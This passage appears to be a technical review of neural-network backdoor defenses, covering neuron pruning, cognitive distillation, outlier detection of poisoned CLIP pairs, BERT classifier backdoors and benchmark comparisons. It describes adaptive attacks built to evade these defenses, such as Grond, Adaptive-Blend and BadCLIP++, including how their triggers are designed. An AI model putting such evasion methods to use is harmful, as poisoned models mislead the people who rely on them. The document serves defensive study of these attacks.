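| Average clean accuracy | 93.54 | 85.75 | 88.10 | 90.64 | 92.18 |

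RNP had the lowest average ASR and the highest accuracy after repair. Much of its lead over ANP comes from the feature collision attack, which makes poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network. Excluding that attack, the average ASR is 8.7% for ANP and 5.3% for RNP.

RNP also worked against a version of BadNets with ten target classes, in which the target was always the class after the true one. It cut the ASR of this attack from 92.18% to 1.24%. Unlike anti-backdoor learning, RNP does not depend on how fast the model learns the backdoor.

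RNP works much less well when the attacker poisons fewer images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it cut the ASR of BadNets to 5.29%, but clean accuracy fell to 84.8%. With 250 poisoned images, or 0.5%, the ASR was zero but accuracy was only 56.32%, and finetuning raised it only to 77.29%. This is a serious limitation because BadNets still works almost perfectly at that rate. Li and colleagues suggest that the neurons behind a weaker backdoor are harder to tell apart from clean ones. RNP also lowered accuracy by about 8 to 12 points on EfficientNet-B0, a compact network.

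More clean data can lower accuracy. With 5,000 clean images instead of 500, it fell below 30% for the CL and Dynamic attacks, possibly because more unlearning causes RNP to delete clean filters by mistake.

The paper tests RNP against two adaptive attacks. In the first, the attacker trains the backdoored network to imitate a clean network's internal activations. RNP still reduced the ASR to 13.22%. In the second, the attacker perturbs the neurons RNP would delete and then finetunes the model. RNP reduced the ASR from 73.36% to 18.09%, compared with 54.01% for ANP.

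### Expose Before You Defend

The unlearned network is also useful to other defenses. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), including Ma and Jiang, built a framework around it in *Expose Before You Defend* (EBYD). The first step, clean unlearning, is essentially RNP's unlearning step and stops when clean accuracy falls below 10% or the loss exceeds 40. The resulting "exposed" model has lost most of its normal function but still responds to the trigger.

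EBYD passes this model and the suspected target class to an existing defense. Neural Cleanse then has to reconstruct a trigger for only one class instead of every class, and fewer normal features interfere with the search. STRIP detects suspicious inputs by overlaying other images on an input and checking whether the prediction stays the same, which tends to happen when a trigger determines the prediction. The exposed model no longer gives stable predictions on clean inputs, so triggered inputs stand out more. To remove the backdoor, EBYD repeats RNP's recovery and pruning steps or uses another repair method.

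The table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10. AUROC measures how well a detector separates two groups, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

| Defense | Measure | Original model | Exposed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detection rate | 52% | 100% |
| STRIP | AUROC | 53.91% | 90.94% |
| Finetuning | ASR / clean accuracy | 38.29% / 92.20% | 6.88% / 89.69% |
| ANP | ASR / clean accuracy | 9.61% / 91.92% | 2.73% / 90.91% |
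| Anti-backdoor learning | ASR / clean accuracy | 37.57% / 86.04% | 10.68% / 90.81% |
| Recovery and pruning | ASR / clean accuracy | 7.53% / 91.04% | 1.37% / 91.40% |

(The paper prints an average of 68% for Neural Cleanse alone, but its ten values average 52%.)

Two of the comparisons are doubtful. Several results for anti-backdoor learning alone match its 2021 paper to two decimals, and that paper used a smaller network, so some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from the network. The exposed version also uses clean images, which ordinary anti-backdoor learning does not. In the last row, recovery and pruning without unlearning left an average ASR of only 7.53%, but in the 2023 ablation they left it above 90% for all five attacks. The two papers may have run this step differently.

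Li and colleagues also tried exposing the backdoor by pruning, finetuning on random labels, and perturbing weights. Clean unlearning was best at preserving the backdoor while removing clean accuracy, but it was not always the best starting point for a repair. With anti-backdoor learning, clean unlearning left one attack based on adversarial noise with a success rate of 94.57%, while weight perturbation reduced that attack's success rate to 0.88%.

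The gains were smaller on text. For BERT classifiers, EBYD's average ASR over six attacks ranged from 16.98% to 24.09% across four datasets, compared with 22.94% to 43.12% for finetuning. The layerwise weight poisoning attack from Fudan was the hardest to remove on three of the four datasets. On SST-2, the attack's ASR was 41.47% after EBYD and 16.17% with ONION, a filter that deletes out-of-place words from the input.

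### Later tests of RNP

RNP performed much worse in Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark of 16 defenses. It preserved clean accuracy but left a high median ASR, and ANP consistently outperformed it. None of the newer pruning methods improved on fine-pruning's median results overall. The benchmark gave defenders 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, so two of the three CIFAR-10 settings had far fewer than RNP's usual 500 images, which may partly explain its poor result.

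In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) tested RNP with its default settings and usual amount of clean data. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 in most attacks. Seven of their attacks also appear in the original RNP paper, including Input-Aware, which that paper calls Dynamic.

| Attack | ASR after RNP, 2023 paper | ASR after RNP, 2025 test | Clean accuracy, 2025 test |
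|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.20% | 13.82% | 84.04% |
| Blend | 0.33% | 57.98% | 94.63% |
| CL | 8.87% | 33.60% | 82.70% |
| Dynamic (Input-Aware) | 15.24% | 0.42% | 92.72% |
| WaNet | 10.98% | 3.17% | 92.86% |
| DFST | 4.61% | 12.68% | 93.29% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 1.09% | 1.56% | 78.63% |

The lower poisoning rate and the default settings may both have made RNP less effective. Clean accuracy did not drop for Blend, so RNP probably deleted too few filters.

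An attack called DFBA builds a backdoor without any training by directly editing the weights of one neuron in each layer except the last. RNP reduced its ASR from 100% to 0.90% with almost no loss of accuracy. A backdoor concentrated in so few neurons is well suited to removal by pruning.

Backdoors that share neurons with the normal task are harder to prune. Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger imitates features of the target class, kept an ASR of 94.59% after RNP, although it wasn't designed to resist pruning. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports a related problem in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. Pruning rarely active neurons, the only kind of pruning the paper tested, did not reliably weaken a clean-label backdoor, because the backdoor had formed in neurons that were also used for the normal task.

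Xu and colleagues then built an attack, Grond, to defeat defenses that inspect a model's parameters. The attacker controls training and supplies the finished model. The trigger is a single pattern of adversarial noise, at most 8/255 per pixel, which the attacker adds to some target-class images without changing their labels. After every epoch, the attacker estimates how strongly each filter can amplify changes in its input. If a filter's estimate is more than three standard deviations above its layer's average, the attacker replaces its weights with the layer's mean. This repeated pruning spreads the backdoor over many filters.

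After RNP, Grond's attack success rate was 85.22% at a poisoning rate of 5%, 94.87% at 1% and 84.63% at 0.5%, with clean accuracy near 92%. A better rule for choosing which neurons to prune might not help much. Xu and colleagues used the actual trigger to find the most sensitive neurons. Pruning them removed ten earlier backdoors with little loss of accuracy, but for Grond the same procedure damaged the model's performance on its normal task.

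Since the trigger is adversarial noise, some of this success could come from the network's ordinary vulnerability to such noise instead of the backdoor. A test on another network, InceptionNeXt, suggests that spreading the backdoor matters too. FT-SAM, a form of finetuning, cut the ASR of the same kind of trigger from 96.81% to 2.37% when the attacker skipped the repeated pruning, but left the ASR at 92.02% when the attacker included that step.

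## Detecting poisoned samples in training sets

Repairing a backdoored model often leaves traces of the backdoor. A defender who has the training data and can find nearly all the poisoned samples can instead delete them and train a new model. Anti-backdoor learning looks for samples that the network fits unusually fast. Ma and collaborators, mostly at the University of Melbourne, later developed two other detectors. One measures how much of an image the model needs for its prediction, and the other measures how isolated a sample is among the model's internal representations.

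### Finding the part of an image that decides the prediction

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, introduced cognitive distillation. For each image x, it searches for a mask m, with one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, that minimizes

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α·‖m‖₁ + β·TV(m), where x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·δ

Here f is the trained network's output and δ is a random color. The image x′ keeps the original pixel where the mask is 1 and uses the random color where it is 0. The first term penalizes any change in the output. The second adds up the mask values, so the search keeps as few pixels as possible. The third, total variation (TV), adds up the differences between neighboring mask values, which makes the mask smooth. The weights α and β balance the three terms, and the search takes 100 steps per image.

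The search fills removed pixels with a color δ that changes at every step. When Huang and colleagues used black instead, the search could remove black pixels without changing the image, so it found only the white squares of a checkerboard trigger.

The method needs no labels and, unlike Neural Cleanse, works on one image at a time instead of one class at a time.

### Why a trigger needs only a small mask

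A network recognizes a horse by combining evidence from much of the animal, so removing most of the horse changes the output. In a triggered image, the trigger alone can determine the output, so the mask only has to keep the trigger, which is nine pixels for a 3×3 patch.

This explanation is less obvious for attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, such as Blend and SIG. But Huang and colleagues found small, scattered masks for all eight such attacks they examined. They suggest that the link between trigger and target class is so simple that the network needs only part of the trigger to learn it.

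To test this, they kept each trigger only where the mask value was above 0.05, restored the clean pixels elsewhere, and trained new models on the result. The reduced triggers covered about 40% of the image. With the full trigger at test time, the attacks worked about as well as before, and three worked slightly better, so part of a trigger is enough to teach a backdoor. The test is weaker evidence that the original model ignored the rest of the trigger, because the new models never saw the rest during training.

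### Detection results by attack

The detection score is the sum of the mask values, and a low sum suggests a trigger. To clean a training set, the defender flags samples that score far below the mean or median. To screen inputs to a finished model, the defender measures the mean and standard deviation of the scores on a few known clean images and sets the threshold some number of standard deviations below the mean.

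The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 training sets with 5% of the images poisoned, averaged over five networks. The frequency detector is a classifier trained to spot triggers in an image's frequency spectrum.

| Attack | Cognitive distillation | Loss (anti-backdoor learning) | STRIP | Frequency detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.03% | 85.64% | 97.89% | 92.32% |
| Trojan | 96.91% | 85.96% | 91.85% | 93.82% |
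| Blend | 93.47% | 88.17% | 84.55% | 80.67% |
| SIG | 96.91% | 97.42% | 81.68% | 62.95% |
| CL | 98.75% | 90.86% | 97.27% | 98.85% |
| Dynamic | 97.97% | 87.97% | 91.49% | 97.82% |
| WaNet | 95.69% | 56.66% | 84.98% | 96.31% |
| Feature collision | 99.17% | 86.61% | 79.84% | 98.65% |
| DFST | 88.96% | 89.10% | 58.08% | 87.62% |
| Nashville (a photo filter) | 98.10% | 76.12% | 51.62% | 70.53% |
| Smooth (hidden from frequency analysis) | 91.09% | 79.53% | 58.52% | 51.32% |

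Cognitive distillation is the only one of the four methods without a serious failure, though it is not always the best. It reached 99% to 100% on traffic signs and on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it worked at poisoning rates from 1% to 10%, though it did slightly worse on the Blend, DFST, Smooth and WaNet attacks at rates above 5%.

The averages don't show how much results differed between networks. For BadNets, the AUROC was 100% on a ResNet-18 but 74.10% on a PreActResNet-101. For Blend, it was 99.92% on the ResNet-18 and 73.66% on a GoogLeNet. Clean samples outnumber poisoned ones by 19 to 1, so most flagged samples can be clean even when the AUROC is moderate. On the PreActResNet-101, the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many flagged samples are poisoned, was only 12.78% for BadNets, compared with about 5% for random flagging.

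The masks can also replace the loss for isolating samples in anti-backdoor learning. Huang and colleagues unlearned the 2.5% of samples with the smallest masks and continued normal training on the 70% with the largest. On average over CIFAR-10 attacks and networks, this gave a lower ASR than isolating samples by loss.

### Biases in face photographs

An accidental shortcut should also produce small masks. Huang and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "blond hair". They trained a classifier for each label and selected the 0.5% of photographs with the smallest masks. They then measured how common every other attribute was in that selection:

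s(j, i) = (P_ij − P_j) / max(P_j, 1 − P_j)

P_j is the share of all photographs with attribute j, and P_ij is its share among those selected for classifier i. If 20% of all photographs have an attribute but 84% of the selected ones do, the score is 0.64/0.80, or 0.8.

The gender classifier's highest-scoring attributes were blond hair and heavy makeup, a bias earlier studies of CelebA had also found. Other scores with an absolute value above 0.8 linked beards to men and makeup to arched eyebrows.

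Brown and black hair had negative scores for gender. The paper takes this to mean that gender is hard to predict for people with these hair colors. A simpler explanation is that a selection with many blond people has fewer people with other hair colors. The scores are best used to decide which photographs to inspect, since a correlation in the selection does not prove that the classifier relies on that attribute.

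### Triggers that escape cognitive distillation

A trigger can evade detection only if it makes the network use about as much of the image as it does for a clean prediction. Huang and colleagues tried to achieve this by enlarging the BadNets patch and making the Blend pattern more visible. Detection became worse, but the patch had to be about as large as the photographed object, which anyone inspecting the data would notice. Very faint triggers, such as a Blend pattern below 2% opacity, were also harder to detect, but they made the attack less successful.

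In a stronger test, the attacker controlled training and added a penalty that spread the network's sensitivity evenly over the pixels of triggered images. The detection AUROC stayed above 80% for patch triggers and for the Dynamic and Blend attacks. The penalty enlarged the masks for triggers that change an image's style, but the success rate of those attacks fell to 40% or less.

Later attacks evaded detection without this loss. In *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024), the mask sizes of clean and triggered images covered a similar range, so no threshold could separate them. HoneypotNet's trigger also evaded detection, but the thief's training set contains no triggered images, so this is evidence against screening a model's inputs rather than against cleaning training data.

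### Why poisoned pairs are isolated in CLIP

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images from the web. Training makes the representations of each image and its own caption more similar relative to those of mismatched pairs in the same batch. The trained model can then classify an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a banana".

To backdoor a CLIP model, an attacker stamps a trigger on some images and gives them captions that name the target. This takes far less poisoned data than attacking an ordinary classifier. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% by poisoning 0.01% of CC3M, a public set of captioned web images, or about 230 of their 2.3 million working pairs. They cite an estimate that an attacker could poison this share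 of a web-scale dataset by buying expired domains for $10.

Such a low poisoning rate also makes the attack easier to detect. The trigger is a strong signal, so CLIP places the triggered images close together, far from the clean ones. The detector compares each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, there is about an 81% chance that the batch contains no other poisoned pair. A poisoned image's nearest neighbors in the batch are therefore nearly always clean and far away, while a clean image usually has similar images nearby.

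### Measuring how isolated a sample is

The simplest measure is k-dist(q), the distance from a sample q to its k-th nearest neighbor. Huang and colleagues used k = 16 and counted both images and captions as neighbors. Some clean regions are naturally sparse, so they also tried the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), which compares q with its own neighbors:

SLOF(q) = average over the k neighbors o of k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)

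If q's sixteenth neighbor is 0.6 away and the corresponding distance for each of its neighbors is 0.3, the SLOF is 2. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) raises each ratio to a power before averaging:

DAO(q) = average over the k neighbors o of (k-dist(q) / k-dist(o))^LID(o)

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of points grows with distance from o. If F(r) is the share of points within distance r of o, LID is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r approaches zero, which equals d when F(r) grows like r^d. Raising a ratio of distances to the power d gives a ratio of densities, so DAO compares densities where SLOF compares distances. In the example above, an LID of 3 gives a DAO score of 8.

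### Detection results on CC3M

The table shows AUROCs for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Huang and colleagues looked for the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR | Loss | Cognitive distillation | k-dist | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 100% | 27.86% | 97.17% | 99.75% | 99.86% |
| Patch, clean-label | 0.07% | 95.0% | 63.50% | 48.68% | 96.75% | 97.06% |
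| Nashville | 0.1% | 78.7% | 61.69% | 98.33% | 99.51% | 99.62% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.07% | 99.19% | 99.82% | 99.85% |
| Blend | 0.1% | 75.9% | 60.07% | 99.64% | 99.82% | 99.88% |
| SIG | 0.1% | 67.3% | 56.88% | 99.06% | 99.67% | 99.69% |
| BLTO (trigger optimized for contrastive learning) | 0.1% | 98.3% | 58.88% | 97.60% | 99.85% | 99.86% |
| Three triggers, three targets | 0.1% | 74.7% | 53.24% | 95.33% | 98.50% | 98.76% |

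Detection was less reliable with a vision transformer as the image encoder. DAO's AUROC fell to 84.50% for Blend and 70.82% for the clean-label patch, although the latter attack had an ASR of only 19.0%. With this encoder, plain k-dist was better than DAO for most single triggers, reaching 99.68% for Blend, so DAO's extra theory brought little practical benefit. A defender can avoid the problem by using a ResNet-50 for detection and training any other model on the cleaned data.

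The argument about random batches is only a partial explanation. By that argument, detection should weaken once a batch holds more than 16 poisoned images, which happens at a poisoning rate of about 0.8%. But for the patch trigger, k-dist still had an AUROC of 100% at a poisoning rate of 5%, or about 100 poisoned images per batch. Triggered images must therefore also lie farther from one another than clean images do from their neighbors. At 10%, k-dist fell to 95.39% and DAO to 64.88%, but raising k to 256 restored both to nearly 100%.

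### Why older detectors do worse on CLIP

Filters such as Spectral Signatures detect outliers within a class, but captions don't sort images into classes. Loss is a weak signal in contrastive learning, and it is noisy because a pair's loss depends on the other pairs in the batch. For the patch trigger, the AUROC of 27.86% means that poisoned pairs usually had a higher loss than clean ones, whereas anti-backdoor learning relies on poisoned samples having a lower loss.

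Huang and colleagues had to reverse cognitive distillation's score to get its seemingly good results in the table, because they found that poisoned images in CLIP tend to have larger masks than clean ones. With the vision transformer, however, the reversed score had an AUROC of 8.40% for the patch, so the original score would have reached 91.60%. A defender who doesn't know the attack cannot tell which direction to use. For the clean-label patch, neither direction works, possibly because the poisoned images keep their varied original captions instead of sharing a template.

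Cognitive distillation is also slow, because it optimizes a mask for every image. Scanning CC3M on four Nvidia A100 GPUs took 11.2 hours, compared with about 15 minutes for k-dist, SLOF or DAO. Those 15 minutes exclude the roughly 100 GPU hours needed to train the CLIP model that supplies the representations.

### Filtering and retraining

At such low poisoning rates, even an excellent detector flags mostly clean data. When DAO finds 95% of the pairs with the patch trigger, it also flags 0.28% of the clean pairs, which is about 6,400 clean pairs for some 220 poisoned ones.

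This matters little if the defender can spare the data. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained the model from scratch. The ASR fell below 1% for most attacks, but was still 9.6% for Nashville and 15.0% for the attack with three targets. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, falling from 17.0% to 16.2% in the patch test. Accuracy was low in all the tests because CC3M is small for CLIP training. Many of the removed pairs were useless, such as placeholder images reading "this image is no longer available" that still had their old captions.

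*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used DAO as a baseline for a new detector, CASCADE. CASCADE finds pairs whose image and caption clearly disagree, then looks for other captions similar to the ones in those pairs. Its average AUROC over nine attacks was 98.67%, compared with 92.94% for DAO.

Part of this comparison is unreliable. DAO's scores for BadNets, Blend, WaNet and SIG are identical to the 2025 paper's vision transformer results, although Chen and colleagues say they tested a ResNet-50 at a different poisoning rate. They also report that DAO finds every BadNets pair while flagging only 2.06% of clean pairs. That would require an AUROC of at least 97.94%, but they report 95.27%.

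The other five scores appear to be new. DAO scored between 94.22% and 97.10% on four attacks, including BadCLIP, which optimizes its trigger for CLIP, but only 82.74% on the clean-label attack CL. After filtering with DAO, BadCLIP's attack success rate fell from 98.85% to 11.62%.

### A birthday cake as an accidental backdoor

Huang and colleagues also ran DAO on the original CC3M, without adding any poisoned samples. Among the highest-scoring samples, they found similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The dataset contains 798 such pictures, about 0.03% of the total and more than a deliberate patch attack needs.

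They adapted Neural Cleanse to search for a pattern that makes CLIP match any image to this caption. With their own model, the pattern worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images. With a public ResNet-50 model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, a second pattern worked on 98.92%. OpenCLIP's developers had trained that model on the larger dataset CC12M, so the explanation requires that CC12M contain similar pictures.

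As a control, Huang and colleagues ran the search twice with "a photo of great white shark" as the target, and the patterns worked on only 45.37% and 13.09% of images. But the shark searches started from random pixels, while the cake search started from one of the cake pictures. An image with a cake pasted over it may match a caption about cake simply because it shows a cake. A control starting from a shark picture would have been fairer. The repeated pictures probably act as a trigger, but the experiment does not show how much of the effect comes from the repetition.

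### Making poisoned features overlap with clean ones

A triggered image can escape the CLIP detector only if its representation is close to those of many clean images. Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who controls training and adds the poisoned samples' SLOF outlier scores to the loss. Detection improved slightly, with SLOF's AUROC rising from 99.86% to 100%. They argue that an attacker would have to hide each poisoned sample in every random batch the defender might draw. They tested only the patch trigger at a poisoning rate of 0.01%.

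Filters for ordinary classifiers, such as Spectral Signatures, rely on the poisoned samples of a class forming a separate cluster. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed two attacks against these filters, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, which bring poisoned and clean features together by changing only the data. The attacks leave some triggered images correctly labeled, so the network must use the image content as well as the trigger.

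This would normally weaken the attack, so the attacker uses faint, varied triggers in the training data and a stronger one at test time. Adaptive-Blend divides its pattern into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them to each training image. Adaptive-Patch adds one of four faint patches to each image, then uses two opaque ones at test time.

Qi and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 150 relabeled images. SPECTRE, the strongest of the four filters, removed at least 96.4% of the poisoned images in each of six standard attacks, but only 6.9% for Adaptive-Blend and none for Adaptive-Patch. After retraining, these two attacks still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time. Removing either part of the design made Adaptive-Blend's poisoned images easier to filter out. SPECTRE removed 67.3% of them when the attack didn't include correctly labeled images. It removed 28.0% when the triggers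 weren't varied and weakened, and that version succeeded only 52.1% of the time even before any defense. The attacks also became easier to detect with 1,000 relabeled images.

They did not test cognitive distillation, which doesn't look for clusters. The attack could still affect it, because a network that relies on the image content as well as the trigger should need a larger mask.

The attack is less directly relevant to the CLIP detector. Varied triggers can prevent poisoned samples from forming a cluster, but DAO measures how far a sample is from its neighbors, and a scattered sample may still be far away. Only the overlap between poisoned and clean features would help the attacker. The weaker results on clean-label attacks suggest that this is possible, because those images keep captions that fit them.

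Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) aim for this overlap in CLIP with *BadCLIP++*. They optimize a small pattern resembling a QR code using two loss terms, one that packs the triggered images close together and one that pulls their center toward ordinary images of the target class. They also insert the target description into the original captions instead of replacing them, which should make a filter like CASCADE less effective. They report an ASR above 99.90% under nineteen defenses with 0.3% of the data poisoned.

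The second loss term is the greater threat to DAO. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, a batch of 2,048 pairs contains about six triggered images. Even if these are tightly clustered, most of a triggered image's 16 nearest neighbors are still clean, so the attack has to move the whole cluster close to clean images to evade DAO. Liang and colleagues describe DAO as a defense that flags low-density outliers, but their overall figure is a success rate, which does not show how many poisoned pairs DAO would find.

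## Benchmarks and attacks that test many backdoor defenses at once

Neural attention distillation (NAD), anti-backdoor learning (ABL) and reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) all did well in the papers that introduced them but often did worse in later ones. Those tests are hard to compare because each team chose its own networks, poisoning rates and settings. BackdoorBench avoids this problem by running every method through the same code. Wu and colleagues implemented 20 attacks and 32 defenses, then tested 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defenses on four datasets and four networks, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. This gave 11,492 results, about three quarters of all possible combinations.

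### How the poisoning rate changes the results

To rank defenses, Wu and colleagues combine the fall in attack success rate (ASR) with the fall in clean accuracy:

score = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the ASR from 100% to 5% and accuracy from 94% to 89% scores 0.95. On all four datasets, most defenses scored high against BadNets and much lower against Blend. Most also did clearly worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three smaller datasets. Even when a repair stopped the trigger from working, the model often still mislabeled triggered images, and this problem grew with the number of classes.

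NAD behaved much like plain finetuning in the CIFAR-10 tests. With both methods, the remaining ASR first rose as the poisoning rate increased, then fell sharply. This similarity is consistent with the attention relation graph study, in which NAD's lead over finetuning almost disappeared. Wu and colleagues mainly discuss trends in their paper and publish the individual scores on an online leaderboard.

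They explain the fall using the CL attack. When 5% of the data was poisoned, the backdoored model was already 99% accurate on the clean images used for finetuning, so finetuning changed it very little. At 10%, it was only 92% accurate, and finetuning changed it much more. But CL alters only images of the target class, which make up 10% of CIFAR-10. A 10% poisoning rate therefore leaves no clean images of that class in the training set, and finetuning probably has to teach the model the class again. This extreme case may not explain the same trend for attacks that poison images from every class.

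Whether ABL worked depended on the poisoning rate. When CL poisoned 10% of the data, all 500 samples that ABL isolated were poisoned. At 5%, none were, so ABL had only clean images to unlearn.

Wu and colleagues found that the loss usually falls faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, as ABL assumes, and that the gap widens with stronger triggers and higher poisoning rates. With BadNets, however, the loss on poisoned samples sometimes fell more slowly, contrary to the ABL paper's findings, although the backdoor worked well in the end. Wu and colleagues suspect that randomly cropping and flipping the training images disrupts BadNets' small patch.

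While training on data poisoned with Blend, they also measured the gradients, which determine how each sample changes the network. Gradients from poisoned samples were larger than those from clean samples and pointed in more similar directions, since they all push the network toward one class. But at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, there were too few poisoned samples to dominate training.

BackdoorBench provides less evidence about how network architecture affects these defenses, because its architecture analysis covers undefended models. Attacks whose changes vary from image to image, such as WaNet, were generally weaker on VGG19 than on networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. BackdoorBench's code includes RNP, but its analysis does not discuss it, so Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark is more informative about that method.

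### Choosing settings without seeing the attack

In BackdoorBench, NAD depended heavily on β, the weight of the attention maps. A large β greatly reduced accuracy, while a small one failed to stop the Blend attack. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured this sensitivity in more detail in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*. They tested eight values of β for NAD and six values of γ, the loss floor, for ABL, against six attacks on a ResNet-18. They then compared the best result for each attack with their own method, adaptive dataset splitting (ASD), which used the same settings throughout. Each cell gives the average ASR, then the average clean accuracy.

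| Defense | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% / 94.2% | 99.9% / 97.4% | 90.1% / 80.0% |
| Fine-pruning | 75.8% / 91.5% | 31.5% / 90.0% | 38.1% / 64.2% |
| NAD | 5.3% / 83.5% | 22.1% / 80.5% | 1.5% / 64.0% |
| ABL | 2.1% / 88.7% | 0.6% / 95.9% | 0.5% / 80.2% |
| ASD | 1.1% / 93.3% | 0.1% / 97.0% | 0.3% / 82.7% |

ABL looks excellent here, but the full search on CIFAR-10 shows how much depends on γ. These are the ASRs that ABL left.

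| γ | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Input-Aware | Reflection | CL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 99.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 1.6% | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 7.7% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 25.6% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 22.6% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 12.5% |

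No value worked against all six attacks, and the ABL paper's standard value of 0.5 failed against five. But on traffic signs and the ImageNet subset, 0.5 worked against every attack except CL. On VGGFace2, a set of face photographs, four of the six attacks kept an ASR above 50% at every value.

A real defender cannot see these ASRs, but one with some trusted test images could pick the γ that gives the highest clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, this rule would have worked every time, leaving an ASR of at most 5.1%. This is probably because a bad γ makes ABL unlearn clean images, which also damages accuracy. But on the ImageNet subset, the rule would have chosen values that left Blend, WaNet and Input-Aware with ASRs of 99.8% to 100%. Wu and colleagues found ABL much less sensitive, but they varied only one setting and used only BadNets and Blend.

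The 2021 NAD paper did not report results for its rule of raising β until clean accuracy falls too far, but Gao and colleagues' figures allow an estimate. If a defender on CIFAR-10 requires at least 88% accuracy and picks the largest β that allows it, the ASR would be 4.6% for BadNets, 10.5% for reflections, 17.2% for Blend, 21.8% for WaNet and 29.7% for Input-Aware. Under CL, no tested β would preserve enough accuracy. If the defender accepts 84%, about ten points below the undefended models, the ASRs would range from 3.4% to 11.8%.

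The rule fails for Blend on traffic signs. At a β of 2,500, accuracy was 96.2% but the ASR was 99.1%. At 7,500, the ASR had fallen to 1.2%, but accuracy had also fallen, to 55.7%.

A defender also cannot safely copy β from a paper. A β of 5,000 cut every CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 45.5% or less, whereas the 2021 paper used values up to 20,000 on a smaller network. The values Gao and colleagues chose as "best" make NAD's accuracy look somewhat worse than necessary. For WaNet, they report an ASR of 6.7% with 71.3% accuracy, but another β gave an ASR of 11.8% with 87.5% accuracy.

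ASD avoids the search, but unlike ABL it needs ten known clean images per class. It starts from these images and gradually adds training samples with a low loss. Later it trains a copy of the model on the whole dataset for one epoch and adds the samples whose loss falls least, because the loss on poisoned samples falls quickly. The model learns from the selected samples with their labels and from the rest without labels. One CIFAR-10 run of ASD took about 10,000 seconds, compared with 3,200 for ABL, but trying six values of γ would make ABL slower.

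Since ASD also relies on poisoned samples being easy to learn, Gao and colleagues designed a trigger that is harder to learn. The attacker trains a clean model, then searches for a pattern that makes the gradients on triggered images small relative to those on clean images, so that the loss on triggered images falls slowly. When the trigger changed pixels by up to 4/255, ABL still cut the ASR to 0.8%, but at 8/255 the ASR after ABL was 99.7%. With ASD, the ASR never exceeded 1.3%.

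Like the attacks with several target classes, this one seems to defeat ABL by altering only the data. But ABL also failed against ordinary attacks at most values of γ, so its settings may explain part of its failure here.

### Relearning a backdoor from a few images

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether repaired models have lost the backdoor by checking how easily they relearn it. Their retuning attack trains the repaired model for five more epochs on a small set of images (1,000 for CIFAR-10). Only 1 to 10 of these carry the trigger and the target label, compared with 2,500 in the original attack at a 5% poisoning rate.

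They compared repaired models with two controls: a clean model that had never had a backdoor, and a backdoored model that they had repaired by finetuning it on images with the real trigger and correct labels. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 before and after retuning. SSBA is an attack that hides a different faint pattern in each image, and feature shift tuning (FST) is a form of finetuning.

| Model | BadNets | Blend | SSBA | CL |
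|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| FST | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |

After retuning, models repaired with ANP returned to an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 82% across the tested settings, and those repaired with FST to about 85%. Three other repairs also failed in most tests. Exceptions included ANP against Blend at a 1% poisoning rate, where the ASR after retuning was only 0.8%.

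This is good evidence that repairs leave part of the backdoor in place, because the same few triggered images taught the clean model almost nothing. Min and colleagues deliberately used very few images. With ten BadNets images instead of five, even a clean model began to learn the backdoor.

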